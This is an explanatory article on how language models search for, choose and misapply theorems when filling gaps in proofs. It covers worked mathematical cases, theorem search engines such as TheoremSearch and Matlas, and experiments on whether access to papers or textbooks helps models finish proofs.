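The theorem gives a bound for p = 2 in a few lines. For d ≥ 3, the polynomial t² − 1/d is a positive multiple of the Gegenbauer polynomial of degree two, so it is positive definite. Setting every cᵢ to 1 shows that the sum of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² − 1/d over all N² pairs is at least 0, so the energy is at least N²/d. Three perpendicular vectors in three-dimensional space attain this bound, since their energy is 3 and N²/d = 9/3 = 3.

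In this case, every model's search returned the author's own source, Schoenberg's paper on positive definite functions on spheres, among its 20 results. Judging by the titles, no model opened it. Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 chose a paper on p-frame energies, whose topic matched the application, and neither returned a grounded statement. DeepSeek V3.2 did not open any paper.

Only Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. It found Schoenberg's theorem, in slightly different notation, in a source on distance geometry. Of the five successes in these cases, this is the only one whose source doesn't appear to be the citing paper.

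Qwen3-235B Thinking returned a true theorem with the right conclusion, that a function is positive definite. But the theorem requires the function to be smooth and its derivatives to have certain signs, and the proof hadn't established either condition. Such conditions can exclude even simple functions. For example, a theorem that required a derivative of constant sign wouldn't cover t², because its derivative, 2t, changes sign at 0.

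Lyu and colleagues stress that the model needed an "if and only if" theorem. The energy bound for p = 2 uses only one direction, that non-negative coefficients imply positive definiteness, so a source stating only that direction could have been enough for the bound. Qwen3-235B Thinking's theorem is also a one-way implication, but it starts from different conditions.

### The fractional heat equation

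Suppose someone can heat and cool only part of a metal ring. The ring is *null-controllable* in time T if they can bring the whole ring to zero by time T from any starting temperature. This is always possible for the ordinary heat equation. In the *fractional heat equation*, a wave with n oscillations around the ring decays like e^(−n^α·t), where α = 2 gives ordinary heat.

Koenig (2018), in *Lack of null-controllability for the fractional heat equation and related equations*, proves that if 0 ≤ α < 1, the fractional heat equation on the real line or a circle isn't null-controllable in any time when the control region ω is an open set smaller than the whole space.

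The proof uses a dual test, an inequality equivalent to null-controllability. It requires any solution without control that is large at time T to have been noticeably large inside ω at some earlier time. Koenig takes a packet of rapid waves, with about n oscillations per unit length, centred away from ω. By time T the packet has shrunk by a factor of at most about e^(C·n^α), but inside ω its size was never more than about e^(−c·n), where C and c are positive constants. When α is less than 1, n eventually outgrows n^α by any factor, so for large n the packet is far larger at time T than it ever was inside ω, and the inequality fails.

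Four models cited a source with this paper's title for their statements. DeepSeek V3.2 returned the theorem above, and the judge accepted it. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 returned true statements about a different equation, domain or time range.

The paper contains several theorems that could cause such a mix-up. One concerns the *Kolmogorov equation* in position x and velocity v. If the control region stays clear of the segment from v = −a to v = a above some position, control fails in any time shorter than a²/2. The theorem does not cover longer times, and for some such regions control does become possible given enough time. A model that cited this theorem for the fractional heat equation would have the wrong equation, the wrong domain, and a result that rules out control only in short times rather than in any time.

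A theorem about a differently named equation can also be the one the proof needs. In the first version of the paper, Koenig states the result for a "rotated" equation, which multiplies the fractional term by a complex number z with positive real part. Setting z = 1 gives the fractional heat equation, so the result covers that equation too. An agent that compared only the equations' names would wrongly reject the theorem.

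An agent can also misapply a theorem by overlooking a difference in notation. *Control of the half-heat equation* (2025) puts the threshold for null-controllability at α = 1/2 instead of 1, because its α is half of Koenig's. An agent that copied "null-controllable if α > 1/2" into a proof using Koenig's notation would claim null-controllability at α = 0.8, where Koenig proved that it is impossible.

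The gap itself may be faulty. According to Lyu and colleagues, the citation behind it points to an earlier special case with a related domain and a time threshold. This is consistent with a remark by Koenig that a special case of the Kolmogorov theorem was already known. If the gap came from that remark, no proof step was missing.

### Symplectic resolutions

Each point of a *character variety* is a way of representing loops on a surface by matrices, up to a change of coordinates. These spaces often have singular points, where they aren't smooth. A *resolution* is a smooth space that maps onto the singular one and agrees with it almost everywhere. Character varieties also carry a *symplectic form*, the kind of structure that links positions and momenta in physics. A *symplectic resolution* is a resolution with a matching form at every point. Bellamy and Schedler need a reason why certain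 singular character varieties have no symplectic resolution.

The reference answer is a general theorem: a singular space that is *Q-factorial* and *terminal* has no proper *crepant* resolution. ("Proper" means, roughly, that the resolution has no missing points.) Since every symplectic resolution is crepant, there is no proper symplectic resolution either. The argument compares what the three conditions imply:

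- If a space is Q-factorial, any resolution that changes it must insert a piece with just one dimension fewer than the whole space.
- If it is terminal, its natural volume form becomes zero along every inserted piece of that size.
- If the resolution is crepant, the volume form has no such zeros.

These can't all hold, so a crepant resolution can't change the space at all. But a singular space has to change to become smooth.

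Both hypotheses matter. The solutions of xy = zw form a three-dimensional space that is terminal and singular at the origin. The space contains the plane x = z = 0, but no multiple of that plane is cut out by a single equation, so the space isn't Q-factorial. It has a crepant resolution that replaces the singular point with a curve, and the argument above doesn't apply because a curve has two dimensions fewer than the space.

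Claude Opus 4.5 returned the general theorem. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-235B Thinking and Kimi K2 Thinking returned grounded but insufficient statements. Lyu and colleagues describe these as results about a special construction called Hamiltonian reduction, estimates of the size of the singular set, and local facts with extra hypotheses.

A size estimate is relevant because Yoshinori Namikawa showed that spaces of this kind are terminal when the singular set's dimension is at least four less than that of the whole space. The estimate can therefore help establish one hypothesis of the general theorem, but not its conclusion.

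The extra hypotheses of the narrower results might hold for these character varieties, but the proof doesn't show that they do. An agent could still use such a result, but it would have to prove the missing hypotheses as well as cite the result.

### Counting cliques

A graph is a set of points (*vertices*) with lines (*edges*) joining some pairs of them. A *clique* is a group of vertices that are all joined to one another. The *signless Laplacian* of a graph is a matrix with each vertex's number of neighbours on the diagonal. Every other entry is 1 if the two vertices are joined and 0 if they are not. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, q(G), measures how densely connected the graph is. If every vertex has r neighbours, q(G) = 2r.

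Split n vertices into k equal groups and join every pair of vertices from different groups. Each vertex has (1 − 1/k)n neighbours, so q(G) = (1 − 1/k)2n. Any k + 1 vertices include two from the same group, which aren't joined, so the graph has no clique of k + 1 vertices.

Zheng and colleagues need to know what happens when q(G) is just above this value. According to the reference answer, if q(G) ≥ (1 − 1/k + ε)2n for some fixed ε > 0, the graph contains at least c·nᵏ⁺¹ cliques of k + 1 vertices, where c > 0 depends only on k and ε. Apart from the constant, this is as many as possible, because n vertices have fewer than nᵏ⁺¹ subsets of size k + 1.

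Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking returned this theorem. GPT-5.2 returned another true theorem with similar assumptions, apparently from the same source, but that theorem concludes only that the graph contains a certain *blow-up* whose parts grow like the logarithm of n. A blow-up replaces each vertex of a small graph with a group of vertices, called a part, and joins every vertex in one part to every vertex in another if the two original vertices were joined.

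GPT-5.2's theorem is far too weak for this proof. If the small graph is a triangle and each group has s vertices, the blow-up contains s³ triangles. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so in a graph with a million vertices, groups of that size would give only about 2,600 triangles, while the proof needs a number proportional to 10¹⁸. The theorem would have been enough for a proof that needed one triangle, and checking its hypotheses wouldn't have revealed the problem.

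### Six checks before citing a theorem

The instructions for Re²Math's judge list six things to compare when deciding whether a theorem closes a gap. An agent can make the same comparison before it cites a theorem.

- The objects must be of the kind the theorem covers. A theorem about the Kolmogorov equation doesn't apply to the fractional heat equation unless the agent can turn one into the other, as setting z = 1 does for the rotated equation.
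- The domain must match. Koenig's theorem covers the whole real line and the circle, and the paper warns that its method seems not to work on an interval.
- Every hypothesis must hold at that point in the proof. Leaving out "Q-factorial" would make the theorem about resolutions false.
- Parameters must lie in the stated range, in the same notation. Koenig's theorem stops just short of α = 1. In 2018 the result at α = 1 was still a conjecture except on the circle, though *Control of the half-heat equation* now includes this case in one dimension.
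- The quantifiers must agree. "Not controllable in any time" is a stronger claim than "not controllable before time a²/2". Similarly, a compactness theorem usually gives convergence for some subsequence, so a proof that needs the whole sequence to converge needs a further argument.
- The conclusion must be strong enough for the next line. In the clique example, the agent has to compare the number of cliques that the theorem guarantees with the number that the proof uses.

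## Tests of theorem search engines

In several of the worked cases, the search never returned a suitable source. For example, Tulenbaev's paper on Steinberg groups was missing from every model's results. A *theorem search engine* addresses this problem by returning individual theorems and lemmas instead of whole papers.

Theorem search engines help when a mathematician describes a theorem they already know. In the main test, the engine listed the right theorem among its first 20 results for 45% of queries, compared with 27% for the better of two chatbots. Engines find the right theorem less often when a model has to work out from a proof which theorem to look for. The studies that count finished proofs cover only search in Lean's formal library. In one of them, an agent with a weak engine finished fewer proofs than an agent with none.

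### Why searching for papers is not enough

A paper's title and abstract describe its main results, but a proof often needs a lemma from somewhere in the middle. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who needed a structure theorem for abelian p-Lie algebras. An answer on the forum MathOverflow led the user to a book, which credited the result to a work from 1967. The user skimmed that work's roughly 100 pages several times without finding the proof. The user then typed a one-sentence description into TheoremSearch, the engine built by Alexander and colleagues, and the first result was the theorem, from a 2009 paper.

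Failed searches also lead mathematicians to prove known results again. Alexander and colleagues cite a study of more than 14,000 withdrawn preprints, 2.5% of which were withdrawn because their results had already appeared in earlier work.

### How a theorem search engine works

TheoremSearch covers 9.2 million statements, almost all from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, often before publication. Its software searches each paper's LaTeX source (the typesetting code) for the commands that mark theorems, lemmas, propositions and corollaries.

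A language model, DeepSeek V3, then briefly describes each statement in plain English. Alexander and colleagues call this description a *slogan* and instruct the model to leave out symbols. This brings the stored text closer to what people type into a search box, such as "a rational variety is simply connected".

Next, an *embedding model* turns each slogan into a vector, in this case a list of 4,096 numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The same model turns a user's query into a vector u, and the engine ranks each slogan's vector v by its *cosine similarity* to u:

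cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, with only two numbers per vector, a query vector (3, 4) has a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 with the slogan vector (4, 3) and 0 with (4, −3).

Calculating the cosine similarity for millions of long vectors would be slow, so the engine first compares shortened versions, with each number reduced to one bit. It then calculates the cosine similarity only for the few hundred best candidates. A search takes about three seconds. An optional *re-ranker* then rescores the top 100. It processes the query and the slogan together, so it can detect distinctions that are lost when each is turned into a vector separately.

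### TheoremSearch against chatbots and Google

Alexander and colleagues tested the engine on 111 queries that three research mathematicians helped write. Each query described a theorem that one of the mathematicians knew from memory, and they didn't see the stored statements or slogans. The table shows how often each system listed the right theorem, or at least the right paper. Google (restricted to arXiv) and arXiv's own search can only return papers.

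| System | Right theorem first | Right theorem in top 20 | Right paper in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv's own search | – | – | 2.7% |
| Google | – | – | 37.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with search | 11.7% | 19.8% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 17.1% | 27.0% | not reported |
| TheoremSearch | 17.1% | 45.0% | 56.8% |
| TheoremSearch with re-ranker | 18.9% | 45.0% | 63.1% |

TheoremSearch and Gemini 3 Pro each put the right theorem first for 19 of the 111 queries, and the re-ranker added only two more. Within the top 20 results, however, TheoremSearch found 50 theorems and Gemini found 30. TheoremSearch would therefore mainly help an agent that can pick the right theorem out of 20 candidates. Part of the difference arose because TheoremSearch's results were more varied. They came from an average of 17 papers per query, compared with 11 for Gemini, and the chatbots often listed several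 theorems from one paper in a row.

Some features of the test favour TheoremSearch. Alexander and colleagues checked that every target theorem was in its collection, so the 45% doesn't account for failures due to missing papers. They also counted a chatbot's answer as a miss if it gave the right theorem with the wrong number. But each query had only one target, so an equivalent theorem from another paper could count as a miss even if it would work just as well in a proof. The results may not carry over to other fields, since 47 of the 65 papers containing the targets are mainly about algebraic geometry.

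The biggest difference between these tests and proof writing is that the mathematicians already knew what the theorem stated. An agent filling a gap in a proof has to infer the statement, and every model that Lyu and colleagues tested failed to do so for most gaps.

### Which design choices mattered

With Gemma 0.3B, a small embedding model, the engine placed 9.0% of the theorems in its top 20 results when it stored raw LaTeX and 25.2% when it stored slogans, which describe the theorems in words. Replacing Gemma with the much larger Qwen3 8B raised the figure for slogans to 45.0%.

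Alexander and colleagues compared other choices on a smaller collection of 7,356 statements, where all the rates are higher because there are fewer wrong answers. The top-20 rate was 84.2% with slogans written by Claude Opus 4.5 and 73.7% with slogans written by DeepSeek V3.1. Telling Qwen3 8B that its task was to retrieve mathematics raised the rate from 61.8% to 73.7%.

Giving the slogan writer the paper's first section as well as the theorem raised the top-20 rate only from 73.7% to 76.3%. The published rates fit a set of 76 queries, so the top 20 gained two queries and the top 10 gained six.

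### Theorems that lose their context

The first section can help because many theorems make little sense outside their paper. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) gives the example of a lemma whose entire text is "If F is reciprocal, then G and H are even." Earlier, the lemma's paper explains that F is a function on the positive numbers with F(x) = F(1/x) for every x, G(t) means F(eᵗ), and H(t) means G(t) + 1. With these definitions the proof takes one line, because G(−t) = F(e⁻ᵗ) = F(1/eᵗ) = F(eᵗ) = G(t), and adding 1 keeps the function even. Without them, an agent can't tell what the lemma is about or whether it applies.

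In *TheoremGraph*, Kurgan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of 11.7 million statements, larger than TheoremSearch's and from the same University of Washington laboratory. They asked the model that wrote the slogans to flag any statement it couldn't summarise from the statement's text alone, and it flagged about 30%. The proof, surrounding text or neighbouring statements supplied enough information for most of these, but the model had to make a best guess for about 218,000.

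One remedy is to store each theorem with its definitions. The blog post *Lost in the Literature* (2026) describes software that collects a paper's definitions and places the relevant ones before each theorem. For example, the software adds a note to a theorem about "(1−ε)-approximate union closed" families of sets, explaining that at least a fraction 1−ε of pairs of sets in such a family have a union that is also in the family.

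Matlas, a theorem search engine described by Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), covers 8.07 million statements from 435,000 journal papers and about 1,900 textbooks. The papers date from 1826 to 2025, so many predate arXiv, which opened in 1991. Ju and colleagues chose published papers partly because peer review makes them more reliable than preprints on average, though not free of errors.

For each document, the software builds a graph with an arrow from every statement to the later ones that depend on it. It starts with the statements that depend on nothing earlier and works forward, expanding each statement with the content of those it depends on. In the example above, it would start with F, use F to expand G, use G to expand H, and then expand the lemma. An error in an early definition can therefore spread to every statement that depends on it. By default, the language model that looks for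 dependencies reads about 4,000 characters at a time, so it may miss a convention from many pages earlier.

Ju and colleagues report no test of Matlas's search results, so it's unclear how much the expansion helps. Some of the same researchers built Rethlas, the agent in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). Rethlas queries Matlas before it searches the web.

### How often a model can restore the context

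Peyronnet and colleagues measured this step because they wanted to use lemmas from new papers as test problems. They took 376 lemmas from papers posted in one week of August 2025 and compared two methods. In the first, a model reads the paper up to the lemma and lists the definitions and assumptions the lemma needs. In the second, the model lists the unfamiliar objects in the lemma, and software picks out paragraphs that mention or seem to define them. A model then extracts the definitions from those paragraphs alone.

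The model next judged whether each lemma was self-contained with its added context. Mathematicians reviewed many of the lemmas it accepted. The last column is the product of the two rates, which estimates the share of all lemmas that the method repaired.

| Model and method | Model accepted | Reviewers confirmed | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all preceding text | 78.5% | 90.0% | 71% |
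| GPT-5, selected paragraphs | 49.4% | 85.0% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all preceding text | 67.4% | 96.5% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, selected paragraphs | 36.9% | 88.4% | 33% |

Reading all the preceding text worked much better, but it required the model to process about 5 to 10 times as much text.

Gemini's overall success rate of 65% may be too high. GPT-5 re-examined the 254 lemmas that Gemini had repaired from the full text and accepted. Human reviewers confirmed all 183 that GPT-5 also accepted, but only 17 of the 71 that it rejected. They therefore confirmed 200 of the 254, or 79%, compared with 96.5% in the table. The lower figure would reduce Gemini's overall success rate to 53%.

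Later rounds of the benchmark used newer papers and stricter filters, and a smaller share of lemmas passed. In February 2026, 358 of 677 lemmas (53%) passed, and in April, 120 of 287 (42%) did.

The judging model was given only the lemma and the extracted context, so it could detect an undefined symbol but not a missing convention. Suppose a paper opens with "all graphs are finite" and later proves that every tree with at least two vertices has a leaf. (A tree is a connected graph without cycles, and a leaf is a vertex with exactly one neighbour.) The lemma looks complete without the convention, but it is false for a path that continues forever in both directions, because every vertex on that path has two neighbours. An agent that used the extracted lemma in a proof about infinite graphs would be relying on a false statement.

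### When similar statements are different theorems

Slogans can also hide differences that are visible in the theorem itself. Kurgan and colleagues encountered this when they paired each statement in Lean's libraries with the most similar slogan from a research paper. GPT-5.4 judged about 100,000 pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 and accepted 48% as matches.

A match could be exact, a generalisation, a special case or one direction of an "if and only if" theorem, and the kind of match could determine whether a proof was complete or had a gap. Of the 676 pairs with a similarity of at least 0.95, GPT-5.4 accepted 96% as matches but called only 43% exact. These figures are approximate, since a human expert who graded ten pairs agreed with GPT-5.4 on eight.

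One rejected pair had a similarity of 0.90, although the Lean statement was "if a ≠ b, then b ≠ a" and the paper's was "if a = b, then b = a". In another pair, with a similarity of 0.92, the paper allowed edges from a vertex to itself and Lean's definition of a graph did not. Claude Opus 4.8 had called this pair an exact match, but the expert rejected it. Kurgan and colleagues explain that slogans leave out the hypotheses and definitions that separate a true match from a near one.

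TheoremSearch shows each theorem's original text alongside its slogan, but it ranks results by their slogans. The original text also doesn't include assumptions stated elsewhere in the paper.

### Searching from a proof

Kurgan and colleagues also tried a task closer to proof writing. They gave a model a theorem and asked it to find the earlier results on which the theorem depends. The model could make six searches with TheoremSearch, each returning ten statements. GPT-5.5 found 26.4% of these earlier results, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 17.0%.

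The right theorem can be hard to find because a theorem and the tools used to prove it can be about different things. The step about cubic threefolds, for example, needed a theorem about cones. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, found about 4% of the results, and training on the task raised this to 7.9%. It wrote sensible queries about the topic but rarely identified the particular theorem that the proof cited. Adding the results that the retrieved statements depend on, and the results that depend on those statements, raised the share found to 13.4% but nearly doubled the number of candidates, from about 60 to 115.

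This test is harder than filling a single gap because the model is given only the theorem, not the lines of the proof that show what is missing. The test also gives no credit for a different theorem that would serve the same purpose.

In another experiment, Kurgan and colleagues did include the surrounding text. They removed one citation from each of 149 passages in recent papers and asked models to identify the missing theorem. This time models did better with ordinary web search than with the theorem database. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the exact theorem in 57.0% of cases with web search, 18.1% with theorem search, and 28.9% when it could also follow links between theorems. ChatGPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did best with web search, by smaller margins.

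This experiment doesn't show which kind of search would help more with unpublished work, though its result seems to contradict the earlier one, in which TheoremSearch beat chatbots with web access. Kurgan and colleagues warn that a model with web access could find the paper a passage came from and read the citation there, much as some models tested by Lyu and colleagues seem to have used the citing paper. The experiment also had no common limit on the number of searches.

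Wei and Hu, in *Towards Theorem Landscapes Beyond Citation Graphs*, tried to build information about proofs into the embeddings. They trained a model on the text of 11.4 million theorems, without slogans, and then on pairs in which the proof of one theorem refers to the other. When the model searched about 1.1 million candidates for theorems from cited papers, its recall in the top 100 was 38.7%, compared with 34.9% before the training on pairs and 31.7% after training on randomly shuffled pairs. Most of the score therefore doesn't depend on information about which theorems proofs use. The test also accepts any theorem from a cited paper, even if the proof needed a different one.

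The model was much better at finding the right area than the right theorem. It rated linked theorems as more similar than unlinked ones 99% of the time when the unlinked theorems came from different papers, but only 65% of the time when they came from the same paper, where guessing would give 50%. In the worked case on the fractional heat equation, several models also chose wrongly between theorems in the same paper.

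Making a search engine better at finding items from descriptions can make it worse at finding the premises of a proof. Kurgan and colleagues tuned their engine on a test from *LeanSearch v2* (2026) in which it had to find an item in Lean's library from a description. This raised the rate at which the right item appeared in the top 10 results from 58.6% to 77.5%, but lowered the engine's score for finding premises from 22.4% to 16.5%.

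### Better search and finished proofs

A hit rate measures how often an engine lists a particular statement or paper, but not whether the statement is sufficient for the proof step. In the worked case on cliques, GPT-5.2 apparently opened a paper containing the right theorem but returned a weaker one. A test that only checks whether the right paper was found would count this as a success. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026) proposes a way to record how results depend on one another. It uses similarity only to suggest candidate theorems, and requires evidence that a theorem's hypotheses are met before recording it as used.

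None of these studies of the research literature measured whether a better search engine leads to more finished proofs. Wei and Hu leave the question open. Peyronnet and colleagues count proofs but don't compare search engines. In their study, GPT-5.5 rated its own proofs correct for 49 of the 120 lemmas from April 2026.

Alexander and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether elliptic surfaces, which each consist of a family of curves, can lose this structure in certain limits. Without TheoremSearch, Claude answered no and gave a plausible but wrong argument. With TheoremSearch, it correctly answered yes and cited specific theorems. Search can therefore correct a mistake, but one question isn't enough to tell how often it does.

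*Lean Finder V2* (2026) compares Claude Code's performance with and without semantic search engines for Lean's library. Running the Sonnet 5 model, Claude Code proved 34.0% of a set of difficult algebra problems without a semantic search engine, 39.3% with the best engine, and only 27.3% with another, LeanExplore, on the same budget. Searching and reading the results use up part of that budget, so poor results leave less for the proof. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) also reports more finished proofs within a fixed budget. Lean rejects any theorem that doesn't fit, so a bad search result in these tests could waste effort but couldn't make a wrong proof count as finished, as it could if the proof were written in ordinary language.

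## Experiments with and without access to the literature

Access to the literature doesn't always help a model finish more proofs. Two reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025 scored about 15 points out of 100 higher on a textbook's exercises when they received relevant passages from the book. Stronger models from 2026 did not do measurably better on open conjectures with access to 476,000 papers, and seeing a textbook's proof of a theorem barely helped them prove it in Lean.

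In each experiment, the same models attempted the same problems with and without the extra text. The experiments differ in the problems used, how the models got the text, and how the proofs were checked.

### Open conjectures and 476,000 papers

The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists sequences of whole numbers, along with conjectures about them. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested models on 492 of these conjectures, which an earlier team had translated into Lean. A conjecture counted as resolved if a model proved it or its negation and a checker accepted the proof. The models ran in a simple loop with a command line, a text editor and a tool that reported the remaining budget. With up to $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%.

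To test whether access to the literature helps, Adamczewski used a random subset of 100 conjectures and raised the budget to $200 each. The same three models ran in the simple loop, in a more elaborate loop, and with an offline copy of 476,000 pure-mathematics arXiv papers, none later than 2022. The nine scores ranged from 28% to 41%, and Adamczewski concludes that neither the papers nor the elaborate loop affected accuracy.

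A sample of 100 conjectures can't rule out a small benefit from the papers. At a success rate of 39%, the standard error of each score is about 5 percentage points. Comparing the results conjecture by conjecture would be more precise, but Adamczewski doesn't report that comparison, and even it might have missed a useful gain. For example, if ten failures became successes and five successes became failures, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time even if the papers made no difference.

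Access to the papers could also have reduced the cost of proofs without visibly raising the success rate. Success rates rose by roughly 10 points for every tenfold increase in spending, so halving the cost of every proof would have added only about 3 points (10 × log₁₀ 2).

Adamczewski does not report how often the agents opened the papers. The description of the test mentions no search engine for the papers, so the agents probably had to search the LaTeX files for keywords from the command line.

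The papers may have contained little of use. For 47% of the 492 conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no links or references. Some conjectures were also settled by computation. In 2013 Zhi-Wei Sun, who proposed 37% of the collection, conjectured that the terms of one sequence satisfy a(n) < 2(pₙ − 1), where pₙ is the nth prime. A model disproved this at n = 550,172, where a(n) is at least 17,135,927 and 2(pₙ − 1) is at most 17,135,926. A paper would probably not have helped much in finding this counterexample.

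Lean also limits how much a paper can help. In an ordinary proof, an author can cite a published theorem without proving it. In these tests, the agent had to find the theorem in Lean's library or prove it from results already in it, so a paper could only supply ideas.

### The textbook's own proof

For an experiment at Meta, *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) collected 341 problems from 24 textbooks, lecture notes and similar sources, with statements that mathematicians had written in Lean. In one condition, the agent received the relevant part of the source, including the proof in ordinary language. In the other, it received only the Lean statement and the definitions used in that statement. Poor search can't explain the experiment's result, because the agents in the first condition were given the right passage.

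Claude Opus 5 solved 204 problems with the source and 200 without it. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with it and 133 without. Opus 5 solved six problems only with the source and two only without it, and Gemini solved ten and seven. Given these counts, the average benefit is unlikely to exceed about 3 percentage points for either model. The test on integer sequences provides much weaker evidence that the effect is small.

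The agents did consult the source on more than 93% of the problems. Arnal and colleagues attribute the result to the models' strong knowledge of mathematics.

The source still mattered in some cases, such as *Rouché's theorem*. The theorem says that if two functions f and g are differentiable in the complex plane and |f − g| < |f| everywhere on a closed curve, then f and g have the same number of zeros inside it. The textbook's proof moves gradually from f to g through the functions f + t(g − f), as t goes from 0 to 1. None of these is zero on the curve, because t(g − f) is smaller in absolute value than f there. The number of zeros inside equals the number of times the function's values wind around 0 as the input travels once around the curve. This whole number can't jump as t changes gradually, so it stays the same. Opus 5 followed this argument and completed the proof. Without the textbook,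 it built the tools for counting zeros but never proved their connection to winding.

The source could also lead the model to an approach that failed. On a problem about approximating matrices, Opus 5 followed the source's argument and lost a condition on the matrix's rank that the proof needed. Without the source, it completed the proof a different way.

Feedback from Lean made a far bigger difference than access to the source. On the 230 problems with a single missing proof, GPT-5.6 Sol solved six when it received the source but had only one attempt, and 163 when it could also test and revise its work.

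### Textbook exercises with retrieved passages

In *Retrieval-Augmented Language Models are Mimetic Theorem Provers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger benefit. They took 25 exercises from each of four textbooks and marked the passages in each book most relevant to each exercise. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) wrote the proofs in ordinary language.

The retrieval system, Dual RAG, uses another model, DeepSeek-V3, to divide a textbook so that each theorem stays with its proof, examples and remarks. The model then adds to each theorem a summary, possible applications and a description of the proof technique. It also expands the exercise with an analysis of what makes it hard and which methods might work. An embedding model compares the expanded texts, and DeepSeek-V3 re-ranks the best matches.

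One exercise, for example, is about random variables with an infinite average. According to the analysis, the standard law of large numbers doesn't apply. The description added to a more general theorem in the book includes its usefulness when the average is infinite, so the two texts now resemble each other, although the originals did not.

This improved the search considerably. For the real-analysis textbook, the first four retrieved passages covered 68.0% of the marked text, compared with 33.8% for plain retrieval. This gain of 34.19 points was the largest of eight, and the smallest was 10.62 points. The test fixed the number of passages but not their length, so longer passages may account for part of the gain.

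Four graders with graduate training in mathematics or a related field gave each proof a mark of 1, 0.5 or 0. The table shows the marks as percentages, with averages calculated from the published figures.

| Model and retrieval | Probability | High-dimensional probability | Real analysis | Topology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, none | 62 | 90 | 80 | 64 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-R1, plain | 70 | 94 | 86 | 82 | 83 |
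| DeepSeek-R1, Dual RAG | 82 | 96 | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| o1, none | 54 | 92 | 60 | 68 | 68.5 |
| o1, plain | 64 | 92 | 68 | 78 | 75.5 |
| o1, Dual RAG | 76 | 98 | 76 | 86 | 84 |

The gains of 15 and 15.5 points from Dual RAG are probably too large to be due to chance. Its lead over plain retrieval is less certain, although Dual RAG did better in all eight comparisons. Retrieval helped least in high-dimensional probability, where both models already scored at least 90.

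Yang and colleagues don't mention hiding from the graders which system had written a proof. At least one proof names the retrieved document it follows, so graders could have known that its system used retrieval, and their expectations could have affected the marks.

### Borrowing a proof technique

Yang and colleagues call the models "mimetic" because they imitate the proofs they retrieve. In one exercise, Sₙ is a running total of independent Poisson-distributed counts, and its expected value μₙ grows without bound. The task is to show that Sₙ/μₙ approaches 1 with probability 1.

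The probability that Sₙ differs from μₙ by more than a fraction ε is at most about e^(−cε²μₙ), for some positive constant c. If the sum of these bounds over all n is finite, then with probability 1 only finitely many such deviations occur. DeepSeek-R1 on its own wrote that the sum is finite, but this is not always true. If the nth count has expected value 1/n, then μₙ is about ln n and the bounds are about n^(−cε²), so their sum is infinite for small ε.

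With retrieval, the model received a different theorem whose proof uses a subsequence. In the example, it is enough to apply the bound at the values of n where μₙ first passes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The kth bound is then about e^(−cε²k²), and these bounds have a finite sum. Between two such values of n, Sₙ can't decrease, and the ratio of (k + 1)² to k² approaches 1, so Sₙ/μₙ stays close to its values at those points. DeepSeek-R1 adapted this method and produced a correct proof. Citing the retrieved theorem would not have closed the gap, because the missing idea was in the theorem's proof.

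The example suggests that a proof can be more useful than a bare statement, but Yang and colleagues didn't compare the two directly. They split the probability exercises into those that need a theorem and those that need a technique. With four passages, Dual RAG improved coverage by 16.9 points for the theorem exercises and 21.1 points for the technique exercises. The published percentages fit groups of 19 and six exercises, so this difference could easily be chance. Coverage also measures what the search found, not how many proofs succeeded.

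Yang and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a research problem in theoretical machine learning. Given papers from arXiv, the model wrote a proof that experts judged essentially correct. It took a lemma from one paper and the structure of its argument from another. Yang and colleagues report no attempt without the papers, so this case doesn't show whether the model needed them.

### Unhelpful and misleading examples

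*MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 35 olympiad problems under three conditions: the problem alone, with a solved problem selected by an embedding model, and with a related solved problem chosen by an expert. Under human grading, the models averaged 61.9% alone, 66.5% with the embedding model's choice and 67.3% with the expert's. When language models graded the answers, the averages were 62.2%, 60.5% and 65.4%, so whether the embedding model's choice raised or lowered the average depended on the grader.

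DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the largest gain under human grading, rising from 84.8% to 97.3% with the expert's choice. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.1% to 87.5%. With only 35 problems, most scores have standard errors of 5 to 8 points, so either change could be due to chance.

Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, tested one model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, on 210 competition problems with a good example, a deliberately bad one, or none. The good example was an equivalent problem with its solution, and the bad one was a problem with similar wording but unrelated mathematics. Accuracy was between 67% and 70% in all three conditions. With the good example, the model solved ten problems it had failed without an example, but failed 13 it had solved without one.

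Rashid and Kellis found that the model was almost always right when it finished within its output limit, and they conclude that retrieval had almost nothing to improve. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the model failed 64 problems on its own and still failed 54 of them when its prompt included the solution to an equivalent problem. It may not have recognised that the solution applied, or it may have spent its limited output working everything out again.

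Irrelevant theorems can make weaker models perform worse. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) gave models hints consisting of the most frequent theorems in a training set, whether or not they suited the problem. On 40 problems, one or two such hints tended to lower the accuracy of final answers from Grok 3 mini and o3-mini. In one case, o3-mini began with a sensible substitution, but after receiving a theorem about means, it dropped the substitution and applied an inequality between means without justifying the step.

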